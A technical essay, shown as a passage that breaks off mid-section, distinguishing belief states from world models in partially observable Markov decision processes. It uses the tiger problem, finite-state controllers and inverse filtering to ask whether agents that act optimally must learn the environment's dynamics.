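# Belief states versus world models in claims about what agents must learn

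## What a belief state is and what a world model is

A belief state is a probability distribution over the situations an agent might currently be in. A world model, in the sense that planning requires, is knowledge of how those situations change when the agent acts and of what it will then observe. Both ideas come from the theory of decisions under uncertainty, where an "agent" is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a program. People easily confuse the two because an agent that follows the textbook method has both. Whether an agent must have both to act well is a separate question, and much of the argument over whether AI systems "must learn world models" depends on distinguishing them.

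### A robot with a map

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces the subject with a robot finding its way around a large office building. The robot sometimes stays put when it tries to move, and sometimes it turns too far. Its sensors can also mistake a corridor for a corner. It has a map, but its location is not marked on it. From its record of moves and sightings, the robot might work out that it is almost certainly in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, with some chance that it is on the fifth.

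That estimate is a belief state. The map, together with how often the wheels slip and the sensors err, describes the dynamics of the building. A robot can have a perfect map and still be lost. It can also be certain of its position, because it is standing at a marked spot, without knowing where the corridors lead.

The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, puts this into mathematics. It consists of a set of hidden states s, a set of actions a, a set of observations o, a reward R(s, a) and two tables of probabilities:

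- T(s' | s, a) is the probability that the state becomes s' when the agent takes action a in state s.
- Z(o | s', a) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s'. (Many authors write O for this table.)

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. T and Z together are the *dynamics*. The agent never sees s. At time t it has only its *history*, the sequence of observations and actions so far, h_t = (o_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}, o_t). A *policy* is a rule that takes a history and returns an action, or a probability for each action. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. The belief state is b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t), the probability of each hidden state given the history.

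Kaelbling and colleagues reject tracking a single best guess about the state, though it would be simpler, because the right action often depends on how unsure the agent is. For example, a robot that is probably on the fourth floor but might well be on the seventh should perhaps go and read a sign.

### How the belief changes, and what stays fixed

When the agent takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one b':

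b'(s') ∝ Z(o | s', a) Σ_s T(s' | s, a) b(s)

The sum uses the transition probabilities to project the old belief forward one step. The factor Z then raises the relative weight of states that make the observation likely. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to one. That total is P(o | b, a), the probability the agent would have assigned to this observation before it arrived.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row. The third is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look alike. The commands EAST and WEST move the robot in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise. If the robot runs into a wall, it stays where it is. It starts with equal probability in each of the three squares that are not the goal, goes EAST and does not see the goal. After the move, but before accounting for the observation,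 the probabilities for the four squares are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The observation rules out the third square, and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. If the robot goes EAST again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities become 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so it is probably in the fourth square, against the east wall.

The belief has changed twice, but T and Z have not changed, and EAST still works nine times in ten. T and Z are also larger. T has 32 entries here and Z has 16, while the belief has four. A single belief state also doesn't show the dynamics. Someone who saw only the numbers 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450 could not tell how reliable EAST is, or even that the squares lie in a row.

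*A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) distinguishes POMDPs from problems with unknown transition probabilities, which a different literature covers. In a POMDP, the decision maker knows every element of the process and gathers information only about the current state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the engineering terms for these two problems. *Filtering* estimates a hidden state when the dynamics are known, and *system identification* estimates the dynamics from data.

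The distinction between a belief state and a world model depends partly on how the states are defined. If a robot does not know which of two buildings it is in, a modeler can include the building in the hidden state, so that the belief covers layouts as well as locations. But updating this larger belief requires its own T and Z, which are again fixed.

### Four parts of an agent

Take any agent with a memory and write m for its internal state. Four things can be present:

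- a *state summary*, the current value m_t;
- an *update rule* u, which gives m_{t+1} = u(m_t, a_t, o_{t+1});
- an *action readout* g, which gives the action a_t = g(m_t);
- a *prediction readout* q, which takes m_t and any candidate action and returns probabilities for the next observation, and perhaps for the reward.

*Learning to Remember the Past by Learning to Predict the Future* (Lambrechts, 2023) uses nearly the same division for recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. It applies the term "world model" to a predictor of reward and next observation that is built on an updatable summary, because the two together can generate trajectories without interacting with the environment. To do this, one chooses an action, draws an observation from q, feeds it to u, and repeats.

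So a world model consists of the update rule and the prediction readout, and a simulated run starts from the state summary. Both parts are needed, because the update rule specifies how memory changes after an observation arrives but not which observations to expect, and the prediction readout alone predicts only one step ahead. The action readout is not part of the world model, but it can hide a gap in it. If q is accurate only for the actions the policy chooses, the agent can predict only the results of its usual behavior, whereas planning also requires predictions about other actions.

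An agent that runs Bayes' rule on explicit tables does all of this in the same calculation. Its prediction readout is the total that the update divides by, such as the 0.667 above. This gives some support to the view that belief updating is already a kind of modeling, but the support depends on how the agent gets its new belief. A lookup table that returned the rescaled numbers would track the belief perfectly without ever producing the total.

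### The classical theorem

The best-known result about belief states is that, in a wide class of control problems with incomplete state information, the belief summarizes the past well enough to choose optimal actions. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, was among the first to treat the control problem in this form, and Monahan credits Striebel with proving the result at about the same time. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, developed the finite case with a machine-maintenance example, where the controller sees outputs that depend only probabilistically on the machine's internal condition. Kaelbling and colleagues later brought the theory from operations research into AI.

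The theorem is that some optimal policy depends on the history only through the belief state. The argument works backward from the end. On the last step, the expected reward of action a is Σ_s b(s) R(s, a), and the history enters this only through b. With more steps to go, the agent also has to weigh what it might observe next and what it would then believe. The probability of each observation is a function of b and a, and the updated belief, written b_{a,o}, is a function of b, a and o. The best achievable value with t steps left is therefore

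V_t(b) = max_a [ Σ_s b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ_o P(o | b, a) V_{t−1}(b_{a,o}) ]

where γ discounts later rewards. Nothing on the right refers to the history except by way of b. With discounting, the result extends to problems that never end. In the standard phrase, the belief is a *sufficient statistic for control*: a summary of the history that loses nothing needed to choose the best action.

The theorem takes T and Z as given, so it has no bearing on whether or how an agent learns them. It shows that one can compute an optimal action from the belief, but it does not imply that an agent must hold the belief. Similarly, one can compute whether a number is even from all its digits, but the last digit is enough. The complete history is also a sufficient statistic, and nobody concludes from this that a competent agent must remember everything it has ever seen.

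Lambrechts defines a summary of the history as sufficient for optimal control if the best policy that reads only the summary earns as much reward as the best policy that reads the whole history. This definition is loose, because any memory that an optimal policy uses counts as sufficient, regardless of what it contains.

In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door, -100 for opening the tiger's door, and -1 for listening, which indicates the correct side with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the game restarts. From the full solution, the researchers extract a "plan graph", a small machine whose nodes represent actions and whose arrows represent observations. If the agent starts with no idea where the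 tiger is, the optimal plan is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the opposite door.

The machine's memory is a whole number between −2 and 2. Bayes' rule gives the favored side a probability of 0.85 at a lead of one and about 0.97 at a lead of two, so each count corresponds to exactly one belief. This is *belief-equivalent memory*, which distinguishes the same histories as the belief does but stores no probabilities. In other problems, a node can stand for a whole region of beliefs, and the machine then stores even less information.

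| Part | Agent that runs Bayes' rule on T and Z | Tiger counter |
|---|---|---|
| State summary | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Lead of one side over the other |
| Update rule | Bayes' rule | Add or subtract one; return to zero after opening a door |
| Action readout | Open a door when one side reaches 0.97, otherwise listen | Open a door at a lead of two, otherwise listen |
| Prediction readout | Chance of each sound after listening | None |

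The missing entry matters when conditions change. If the accuracy of listening falls from 0.85 to 0.65, the optimal machine waits for a lead of five. An agent that has Z could be told the new accuracy and work out the new threshold, but the counter contains nothing from which to calculate it. The people who built the counter needed the dynamics to design it but did not include them in it.

### Who calls what a world model

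Authors disagree about which of these parts to call a world model. Zhu calls the term surprisingly ambiguous and deliberately defines it broadly, as a learned representation of an environment's "structure, state, or dynamics", so a representation of any one of the three qualifies. Other authors define it more narrowly.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use "world model" only for predictive models that an agent can use to plan, and explicitly exclude representations of the environment's state alone. Formally, their world model is an approximation of the transition probabilities whose error stays below a stated bound. They aim to prove that one can recover such a model from the choices of agents that achieve many goals. They need the narrower definition because their environments are fully observed. The agent observes the state directly, so if representing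 the state were enough, the claim that agents contain world models would be close to trivial.

Recent surveys mostly reserve the term "world model" for predictive models. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines a world model as a predictive model of how agent and environment evolve together, and classifies robot controllers that turn images and instructions into movements as primarily policies. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) organizes the subject around questions of the form "what happens if I do this?", and counts a weather emulator as a world model even with no planner attached. The argument for this usage is that only a predictive model lets an agent evaluate a course of action it has never taken.

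Kim and Hwang (2025), in *CoEx*, instead call the belief state "functionally equivalent" to a world model. CoEx is a large language model agent that plays text adventures and other games in which much of the world is out of sight. They define a world model as a mechanism by which such an agent can estimate a task-sufficient state, meaning the smallest set of facts about the world that it needs to plan well toward its goal. The equivalence follows from this definition, so the definition needs a defense. A reasonable one is that a language model already has general knowledge about how trap doors and lanterns behave, but its picture of where things are now goes out of date, so an engineer building this kind of agent has to add a record of the current state. CoEx keeps an explicit record of the agent's location, its possessions, the objects it has found and the facts it has learned, and revises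 the record during play.

Still, the record fits the terminology only loosely. It holds definite entries in code and prose where a POMDP belief would hold a probability distribution. In the text game *Zork*, one of the learned facts is that an attempt to go north produced an error, which may indicate a dead end. That fact describes what an action does, so the belief record includes some information about the dynamics.

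Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make a more careful case for the state-only usage in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. They want a criterion that experimenters can check, so they say a network uses a world model if its computation passes through a representation of the state of whatever generated its input. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that turns camera images into motor commands through an internal state that is enough to determine its motion. They add conditions to exclude cases where the representation follows trivially from the data or the task, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. This usage is attractive because researchers can test for such a state with a probe, a simple map fitted from a network's activations to the quantity of interest. Testing whether a network could predict the results of actions it never takes is harder.

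A third group counts both kinds of knowledge as part of a world model. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) starts from the POMDP and argues that competent behavior under partial observation requires a belief and a way of updating it. Its world model covers the hidden state, how observations arise from it, and how it changes under action. The team holds that inferring the current state should come first and that prediction should serve that inference. On this view, a video generator can produce realistic futures and still be useless for control because it has lost track of something off screen. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) makes a similar division into observation, state and dynamics. This usage is sensible because a simulator needs a starting point, and a robot that doesn't know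 where it is can't make a forecast from transition probabilities alone. However, it also means that a researcher who finds a belief inside a network has found part of a world model, and people who repeat the finding tend to leave out "part of".

The method in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) has both a world model and a belief state, and the paper names them separately. A language model reads about ten recorded trajectories and writes short programs for the transition, observation, reward and starting probabilities. Those programs are the world model, and the system computes the belief by running them during play. Using separate names seems better than calling both a "model". Another reason to separate them is that the regulator theorems of control theory use "model" in yet another sense.

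These definitions classify the tiger counter differently, even if everyone agrees on how it works. Under Kim and Hwang's definition, it is a world model because it tracks everything about the state that the task requires. It might also meet Li and colleagues' definition, depending on their conditions against trivial cases. It is incomplete under the Shanghai team's definition, and it is not a world model under Richens and colleagues' because it includes no estimate of what any action does. From here on, "world model" without qualification means knowledge of the dynamics, including the consequences of actions that the policy would never choose. If the term covered both the counter and a full simulator, we could not use it to ask whether an agent that acts well needs the simulator.

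## Acting optimally with belief-equivalent memory and no model of the dynamics

An agent in the tiger problem can act optimally without a simulator, and the problem is small enough to check this by hand. Kaelbling and colleagues give rewards of 10 for the prize, −100 for the tiger and −1 for listening, which is accurate with probability 0.85. The calculation also needs a discount. *POMDP Example Domains*, a collection of standard test problems, lists the original version with a discount of 0.75, so a reward that arrives one step later counts for three-quarters as much.

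### Why "open at two" is optimal

Once the tiger's position is fixed, each sound is right or wrong independently of the others. A sound from the left therefore multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and a sound from the right divides them by the same amount. Opposite sounds cancel. Let d be the number of sounds from one side minus the number from the other since a door last opened. The probability that the tiger is on the first side is then

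b(d) = 0.85^d / (0.85^d + 0.15^d)

This is 0.5 at d = 0, 0.85 at d = 1, 0.970 at d = 2 and 0.995 at d = 3. The order of the sounds doesn't matter, so the count is belief-equivalent memory.

The rule is to listen until the lead reaches two, open the opposite door, and go back to zero. Write V0, V1 and V2 for the expected discounted reward from a lead of zero, one and two onward. The two sides are symmetric, so three values cover all five counts:

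V0 = −1 + 0.75 V1

V1 = −1 + 0.75 (0.745 V2 + 0.255 V0)

V2 = 6.68 + 0.75 V0

The number 0.745 is the probability that a second sound agrees with the first, because both are right or both are wrong (0.85² + 0.15²). The 6.68 is the average result of opening a door at a lead of two, 0.970 × 10 − 0.030 × 100. The solution is V0 = 1.93, V1 = 3.91 and V2 = 8.13. Hahsler and Kamalzadeh's *pomdp*, a guide to a software package that solves such problems, gives the same starting value of 1.93 from a numerical solver.

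With discounting, a policy is optimal if the agent can never gain by departing from it for one step and then returning to it. There are only a few departures to check:

- Opening a door at a lead of one brings 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 immediately. Adding 0.75 V0 for the next round gives −5.05, well below the 3.91 from listening. Opening at zero is far worse, at about −43.5.
- Listening again at a lead of two takes the agent to a lead of three with probability 0.829 and back to one otherwise. Opening at three is worth 10.85, so listening is worth −1 + 0.75 (0.829 × 10.85 + 0.171 × 3.91) = 6.25, compared with 8.13 for opening now.
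- At larger leads, opening is worth even more than 8.13. Listening is never worth more than 7.59, because even a certain prize followed by a new round is worth only 11.45, and the agent would get it one step later and pay 1 for the delay.

So the rule is optimal. The solver's output is a graph with five nodes, which amounts to this table:

| Lead | Action | Lead after a sound from the left | Lead after a sound from the right |
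|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to the left | Open right door | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to the left | Listen | 2 to the left | 0 |
| 0 | Listen | 1 to the left | 1 to the right |
| 1 to the right | Listen | 0 | 2 to the right |
| 2 to the right | Open left door | 0 | 0 |

That is the whole agent. It contains no probabilities and no rewards.

### The same counter in different worlds

If listening is correct with probability p instead of 0.85, the equations keep their form. The probability of agreement becomes a = p² + (1 − p)², and the average result of opening at a lead of two becomes 10 − 110 (1 − p)²/a.

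The same counter with the same rule is optimal for p between about 0.81 and 0.95. Above that range, a single sound is strong enough evidence that opening at a lead of one is better. At p = 0.951, listening at a lead of one is still slightly better, at 8.89 against 8.86, but at 0.952 opening is better, at 8.99 against 8.92. Below the range, a lead of two is too weak to justify opening. At p = 0.810, opening at a lead of two is worth 4.14 and listening again is worth 4.13, but at 0.809 listening again is worth more.

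| Accuracy of listening | Chance that two successive sounds agree | Chance that the tiger is where the agent thinks at a lead of two | Average number of listens before opening | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.948 | 2.9 | −0.17 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.970 | 2.7 | 1.93 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.997 | 2.2 | 5.64 |

The optimal agent is the same in all three rows, so it cannot work out from its counter and rule how often the next sound will agree with the last, how likely it is to meet the tiger when it opens a door, or whether the game is worth playing. An agent with Z could calculate all three. A tally of how often successive sounds agreed would let an agent without Z estimate some of them, but acting optimally doesn't require that extra memory.

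Outside this range the rule changes. A lead of three is best for accuracies from about 0.72 to 0.81, and at 0.65 the same method gives the lead of five that Kaelbling and colleagues report. So the rule determines the accuracy of listening only to within a broad interval.

The transition probabilities can also change somewhat without changing the optimal rule. In the original problem, the tiger is equally likely to end up on either side after a door opens. Suppose instead that it starts each round on the left with probability 0.6, with listening again correct 85 percent of the time. The counts now correspond to different beliefs. After one net sound from the left, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.895, but after one net sound from the right, it is on the right with probability only 0.791. The same counter and rule are still optimal, as they are for any starting probability between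 about 0.36 and 0.64. The agent also earns the same 1.93 on average, because the rule treats the two sides alike. "Open at two" is still optimal with a discount of 0.95, as in a later version of the problem, although its value rises to about 19.4.

This slack matters to engineers because sensors degrade in use. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, ask how far the observation probabilities can move from their assumed values before a fixed policy's value falls below a chosen threshold. The policy's worst-case value never rises as the permitted deviation grows, so their algorithm can approximate the limit by bisection. They test whether the policy remains good enough, not whether it remains optimal. But they too treat a single policy as compatible with a range of observation probabilities, and the analyst must supply the model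 to compute that range.

### Finite-state controllers

The plan graph behind the tiger counter is a *finite-state controller*, which consists of a finite set of memory nodes, an action for each node and a rule that gives the next node for each observation. In some versions, the action also depends on the latest observation. The formal definition in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) adds a function that picks the starting node from the initial belief, but does not include T or Z. Like the tiger counter, such a controller has no prediction readout. Hansen points out in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs* that an agent can run one without maintaining a belief.

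The tiger result generalizes to some but not all POMDPs. Hansen notes that an optimal finite-state controller exists whenever the optimal value, plotted over all possible beliefs, consists of finitely many flat pieces. Some POMDPs don't meet this condition, and in some of them no finite controller is optimal. For these, *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* (Hansen, 1998) gives a weaker guarantee, that an algorithm that alternately evaluates and improves a controller will get within any chosen margin of the optimum after finitely many rounds.

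However, the controller may have to be large. Hansen tried the algorithm on nine test problems with about nine hidden states on average, and five had small optimal controllers. For the other four, the algorithm produced controllers with up to several hundred nodes and still had not reached the optimum. A finite controller with no stored dynamics can therefore be exactly optimal for many problems but not all, and approximately optimal for every finite POMDP with discounting.

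An optimal controller can also store much less information than the belief does. Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues (1999), in *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments*, describe an agent that travels along a corridor between a loading point and an unloading point. It earns a reward each time it returns with a load. It recognizes the two ends but cannot tell the places in between apart or see whether it is loaded. With eight locations, there are 14 hidden states. The controller needs only two memory nodes, one for heading toward the loading point and one for heading back, and it switches between them at each end. If the agent's moves are reliable, the belief tracks its position in the corridor, whereas the controller stores only the direction of travel. The same two nodes would be optimal in a corridor of any length, so they don't encode the length of this one.

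Other problems need a much finer memory. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, prove lower bounds on how much an agent must lose when its memory is too small. In one of their examples, a hidden object moves by random steps around a ring of K places, and the agent earns 1 whenever it names the object's current place. At each time, the sensor reports either the place, with probability q, or only the latest step. If no readings go missing and the agent has M memory states, where M is a power of two that divides K, then the best controller falls short of the optimum by

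γ(1 − q)/(1 − γ) × (1 − M/K)

With K = 16, M = 8, q = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the loss is 2.25 out of a possible 10. The loss disappears only when M reaches K, so an optimal agent has to track the object's location.

But the agent doesn't need the probabilities. An optimal rule is to use the reported place if there is one and otherwise add the reported step to the previous place. This rule depends on steps adding up around a ring, but it works for every value of q and every distribution of step sizes. The agent needs a memory of the state, as Kutay and colleagues have proved, but it doesn't need a record of how often the object moves or how far.

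### Knowledge used to build a policy and knowledge the policy holds

There is a natural reply to all of this: someone had to know the dynamics in order to find the controller. For planning, this is true. Kaelbling and colleagues define planning as finding the best way to behave given a complete and correct model. Hansen's algorithm evaluates a controller by solving one equation for each node i and hidden state s:

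v_i(s) = R(s, a_i) + γ Σ_{s',o} T(s' | s, a_i) Z(o | s', a_i) v_{l(i,o)}(s')

Here a_i is the action at node i, and l(i, o) is the next node after observation o. The three tiger equations are a condensed form of this system. T and Z appear in the equations, but the controller consists only of the actions a_i and the links l(i, o), so a planner can discard the model once it has found them.

A learner can find a controller without a model of the environment. Meuleau and colleagues do this by trial and error, using controllers that choose actions and next nodes at random, with adjustable probabilities. The probability of a complete run is the product of the environment's probabilities for each observation and reward and the controller's probabilities for each action and next node. To improve the controller, the learner must calculate how the logarithm of this product changes as the controller's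 probabilities are adjusted. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the calculation because they don't depend on the controller's probabilities. The learner can then estimate which way to adjust the controller's probabilities from its own choices and the rewards that followed.

Meuleau and colleagues tested the method on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, with the speeds of both hidden from the learner. Policies without memory failed. Controllers with two to ten nodes gradually improved, and those with more nodes did better. The researchers stopped after 500,000 trials without knowing whether performance would have kept rising. The experiment shows that a learner can find a useful controller with no estimate of T or Z at any stage. Trial and error may not find the best controller, though, because the method guarantees only a local optimum,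 meaning a controller that small adjustments cannot improve.

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) trains a recurrent network in a simulator with a model-free method, then fits a small controller that imitates the network's choices. It uses the full, known model to calculate exactly how well the controller performs. On one problem with 314,000 hidden states, controllers with three nodes scored 0.84, compared with 0.58 for a leading planner that worked directly from the model for 30 minutes. The planner did better on a smaller problem. The controllers are more complex than their three nodes suggest, because the action also depends on the current observation, and the larger problem has 158,000 possible observations. Nobody has shown that these controllers are optimal.

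The same researchers also look for a single controller that can handle a whole family of POMDPs. The members share states, observations and actions but differ in their transition probabilities and rewards. The researchers judge a controller by its worst result in the family. For one family of 12,000 POMDPs, the controllers have about three nodes on average, which is hardly enough to contain 12,000 transition tables.

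These cases suggest separating what the designer or training process used, what the finished policy reflects, and what the agent can use. To build the tiger counter, a planner uses T, Z, the rewards and the discount, while a learner uses a long series of trials. The finished counter reflects some of that information. Someone who knows the rewards and the discount, and that the counter is optimal, can infer that listening is correct between about 81 and 95 percent of the time. The counter returns to zero after a door opens because old evidence is then worthless, and its steps up and down are equal because sounds from the two sides are equally reliable.

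People who regard belief updating as a kind of model can fairly cite these features. The counter's update rule has the structure of its world built into it, in the sense that it fits some worlds and not others. However, an outsider who infers the accuracy of listening already has most of the knowledge needed, including the rewards, and assumes that the policy is optimal. The agent has none of this, so it cannot make the inference.

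What an agent can use depends on the calculations it can perform while it runs, and its behavior may not reveal them. For example, RECAP, the controller design that Kutay and colleagues propose, has as its memory a pointer to one entry in a short list of representative beliefs. At each step it corrects that belief using Z and the new observation, chooses an action, projects the belief forward using T, and replaces the result with an entry from the list. Because the list and the set of observations are both finite, a programmer could compute the action and next entry for every combination in advance, store them in a table, and delete T and Z. The table and the original agent would then make the same choices in that task indefinitely, so an observer who watched only that task could not tell them apart. But the original, like any agent that has Z, could use a new figure for the sensor's accuracy,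 and the table could not.

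## When tracking a belief does reveal or require the dynamics

Someone who sees how an agent's probabilities change after each action and observation, from every starting belief, can usually work out the tables T and Z exactly, whereas watching what the agent does on one task may not show whether it holds them. Belief states and world models also differ less when the agent doesn't initially know the dynamics, because its belief state then has to cover them.

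### From the update rule to the dynamics

Fix an action a, and for each observation o define a matrix with one column for each old state s and one row for each new state s':

M_o(s', s) = Z(o | s', a) T(s' | s, a)

Each entry of M_o is the probability that, starting from s, the state becomes s' and the agent observes o. Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief b by M_o and divides the result by the sum of its entries. With one exception, this division discards only the overall scale of M_o. Doubling every entry of M_o, for example, leaves the new belief unchanged.

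To see why, suppose that another matrix N gives the same new belief as M_o from every starting belief. Begin with an agent that is certain of state i. Multiplying by M_o picks out column i, so column i of N must be some multiple k_i of column i of M_o. Now take an agent that divides its belief evenly between states i and j. N produces k_i times the first column plus k_j times the second, and this must be proportional to the plain sum of the two columns. If the columns point in different directions, that is possible only when k_i = k_j. If they point in the same direction, the comparison is uninformative, but any third column with a different direction forces both multiples to equal its own. Such a column exists whenever M_o has rank at least two, meaning that its columns are not all multiples of a single column. All the multiples are then equal, and N is M_o times a constant. (A column of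 zeros marks a state from which o cannot occur, and N must have zeros there too.)

The scales remain. Let m_o be the vector of column sums of M_o. Its entry for state s is P(o | s, a), the probability of observing o after taking action a in s. From any state, the probabilities of all the observations must add up to one:

Σ_o m_o(s) = 1 for every s

If the vectors m_o are linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others, only one choice of scales satisfies this. The dynamics follow:

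T(s' | s, a) = Σ_o M_o(s', s)

Z(o | s', a) = M_o(s', s) / T(s' | s, a)

The second line works with any s from which s' is reachable. Repeating the procedure for each action gives the complete tables.

Mattila, Rojas and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models with Applications to Counter-Adversarial Autonomous Systems*, proved a version of this result for systems without actions. They assume that every entry of both tables is positive and that both have full column rank, which is stronger than the rank-two condition. Under these assumptions, an observer doesn't need the updates from every belief. With X hidden states, updates from X + 1 suitable beliefs for each observation are enough. Up to scale, M_o has X² − 1 unknown entries, and each update supplies X − 1 equations, so X + 1 updates supply as many equations as there are unknowns.

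The tiger problem has two hidden states, so an observer needs three beliefs, which is exactly how many the problem supplies. An agent that follows the optimal rule listens when its probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.15, 0.5 or 0.85, and a sound from the left moves these to 0.5, 0.85 and 0.970. Up to scale, the only matrix that does this has 17 and 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a sound from the right, the diagonal is 3 and 17. The scales c and c' must satisfy 17c + 3c' = 1 and 3c + 17c' = 1, so both are 1/20. The diagonals become 0.85 and 0.15 for a sound from the left and 0.15 and 0.85 for a sound from the right, and the two matrices add up to the identity. The observer has learned from the agent's beliefs that listening identifies the correct side 85 percent of the time and that the tiger stays put while the agent listens.

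Mattila and colleagues also tested a harder task, in which the observer sees the sequence of beliefs but not the observations that caused them. In one simulation, a hidden object moved at random among five places and a noisy sensor gave one of three readings. Their algorithm usually recovered both the movement probabilities and the sensor probabilities from about 50 successive beliefs, in around half a minute.

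It recovers the tables that the agent uses, which may be wrong. Mattila and colleagues exploit this in an example where an autonomous adversary tracks its opponent with a badly calibrated sensor. If the opponent knows the adversary's costs, and the adversary's actions vary smoothly enough with its beliefs, the opponent can infer the beliefs from the actions, then the adversary's assumed dynamics, and then what the adversary must have observed. By comparing those observations with its own true positions, the opponent can eventually estimate the sensor's accuracy better than the adversary does. The tiger agent's actions reveal less, because it listens whether its belief is 0.15, 0.5 or 0.85.

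### Where the recovery fails

When M_o has rank one, the new belief doesn't depend on the old one. For example, if a robot's sensors always show exactly where it is, the robot is certain of its position after each observation, and that update is correct for every possible transition table. Its beliefs therefore reveal nothing about T. The same is true in a fully observed environment, which is why Richens and colleagues look for the dynamics in an agent's choices.

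The update rule does not determine the scales when there are more observations than hidden states, because the vectors m_o then cannot all be independent. Suppose that listening for the tiger sometimes yields only silence, with probability q whichever side the tiger is on. Silence leaves the belief unchanged, and a sound changes it as before, so the update rule is the same for every q. An observer can still recover T and how reliable the sounds are, because T is invertible here. But an agent with this update rule might expect silence one time in ten or nine times in ten, which matters to anyone deciding whether listening is worthwhile.

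Economists who study biased reasoning have found the same gap. In *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, Bohren and Hauser (2024) take a person's prior and a rule that assigns a new belief to each possible signal, and ask which models of the signals' source would make that rule agree with Bayes' theorem. Under a mild condition at least one such model exists, but in general there are many. Adding the person's forecast of their own future beliefs narrows these to essentially one. In the tiger example, the forecast would include q, the probability that the next observation leaves the belief unchanged. The update rule doesn't supply this forecast because it applies only after the observation arrives.

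The word "essentially" covers cases where different signals lead to the same new belief. If the tiger's growl is sometimes high and sometimes low, for reasons unrelated to its position, neither the updates nor the forecast shows how often each pitch occurs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) allows for such observations when estimating an adversary's belief from outside.

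Most agents also reach only some of the possible beliefs. If listening is right 96 percent of the time, the best rule in the tiger problem is to open a door after a single sound. The agent then listens only when its belief is 0.5, and the sound moves that belief to 0.96 or 0.04. Those two updates fit a tiger that stays put, but they also fit a tiger that jumps to a random side just before each sound. Opening doors reveals little even at the original listening accuracy. The agent opens the right-hand door only when it is 97 percent sure that the tiger is on the left, and its belief then returns to 0.5. That update doesn't show where the tiger would go if the agent opened the tiger's door by mistake. For an action the agent never takes, there are no updates to observe, so a record of beliefs under a single policy can contain much less than a world model.

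### Probabilities and bare labels

The derivation also requires beliefs to be expressed as probabilities. The tiger counter's update rule is the same for any listening accuracy p, which appears only in the formula that converts a lead into a probability.

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, use such a counter as an example. They interpret a count of k as the belief of a reasoner whose signals are right 75 percent of the time, which makes the odds 3^k to one. Every step of the counter then follows Bayes' rule. The same would be true if the signals were right 60 or 85 percent of the time, and they point out that a machine's internal workings may not determine which interpretation is correct.

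To fit a probe for beliefs inside a neural network, a researcher has to compute the correct belief at every step, which takes T and Z. If the network contains only the counter and listening is right 85 percent of the time, a flexible probe will learn to output 0.85 at a lead of one and 0.970 at a lead of two. If listening is right 95 percent of the time, the probe will learn 0.95 and 0.997 from the same network. Someone could apply the derivation to either set of outputs and recover p, but the researcher supplied that p when fitting the probe. The successful fit therefore shows that the network has belief-equivalent memory, but not that it has the probabilities.

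How much it helps to restrict the probe to linear maps depends on what the researcher asks it to predict. If the network stores its five counts at equal distances along a line, no linear map turns them into the probabilities 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97. An exact linear fit to the probabilities would therefore be evidence that the network spaces its states in a way that depends on the accuracy p. At an accuracy of 85 percent, the step from a lead of one to a lead of two should be about a third as long as the step from zero to one, and at 95 percent about a tenth. But if the researcher fits the log-odds instead, evenly spaced counts give an exact fit at every accuracy. The log-odds are d × log(p / (1 − p)), where d is the lead, so the slope of the fitted line can supply the factor that depends on p.

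Even an agent with calibrated probabilities may be unable to make predictions, because its new belief no longer contains the probability of the observation that produced it. An outsider can reconstruct that probability by collecting updates from several beliefs and solving equations, but an agent that only applies its update once per step doesn't do this. People who regard belief updating as a kind of model are right that a calibrated rule that works from every belief, for every action, contains the information in T and Z, except where the recovery fails. Whether the agent can use that information to compare actions depends on what else it can compute.

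### When the dynamics are hidden too

So far the agent's designer or its training has settled T and Z in advance. Suppose instead that they depend on unknown parameters θ, which stay fixed during the task. One can treat θ as part of the hidden state, so that the belief covers pairs (s, θ):

b'(s', θ) ∝ Σ_s Z_θ(o | s', a) T_θ(s' | s, a) b(s, θ)

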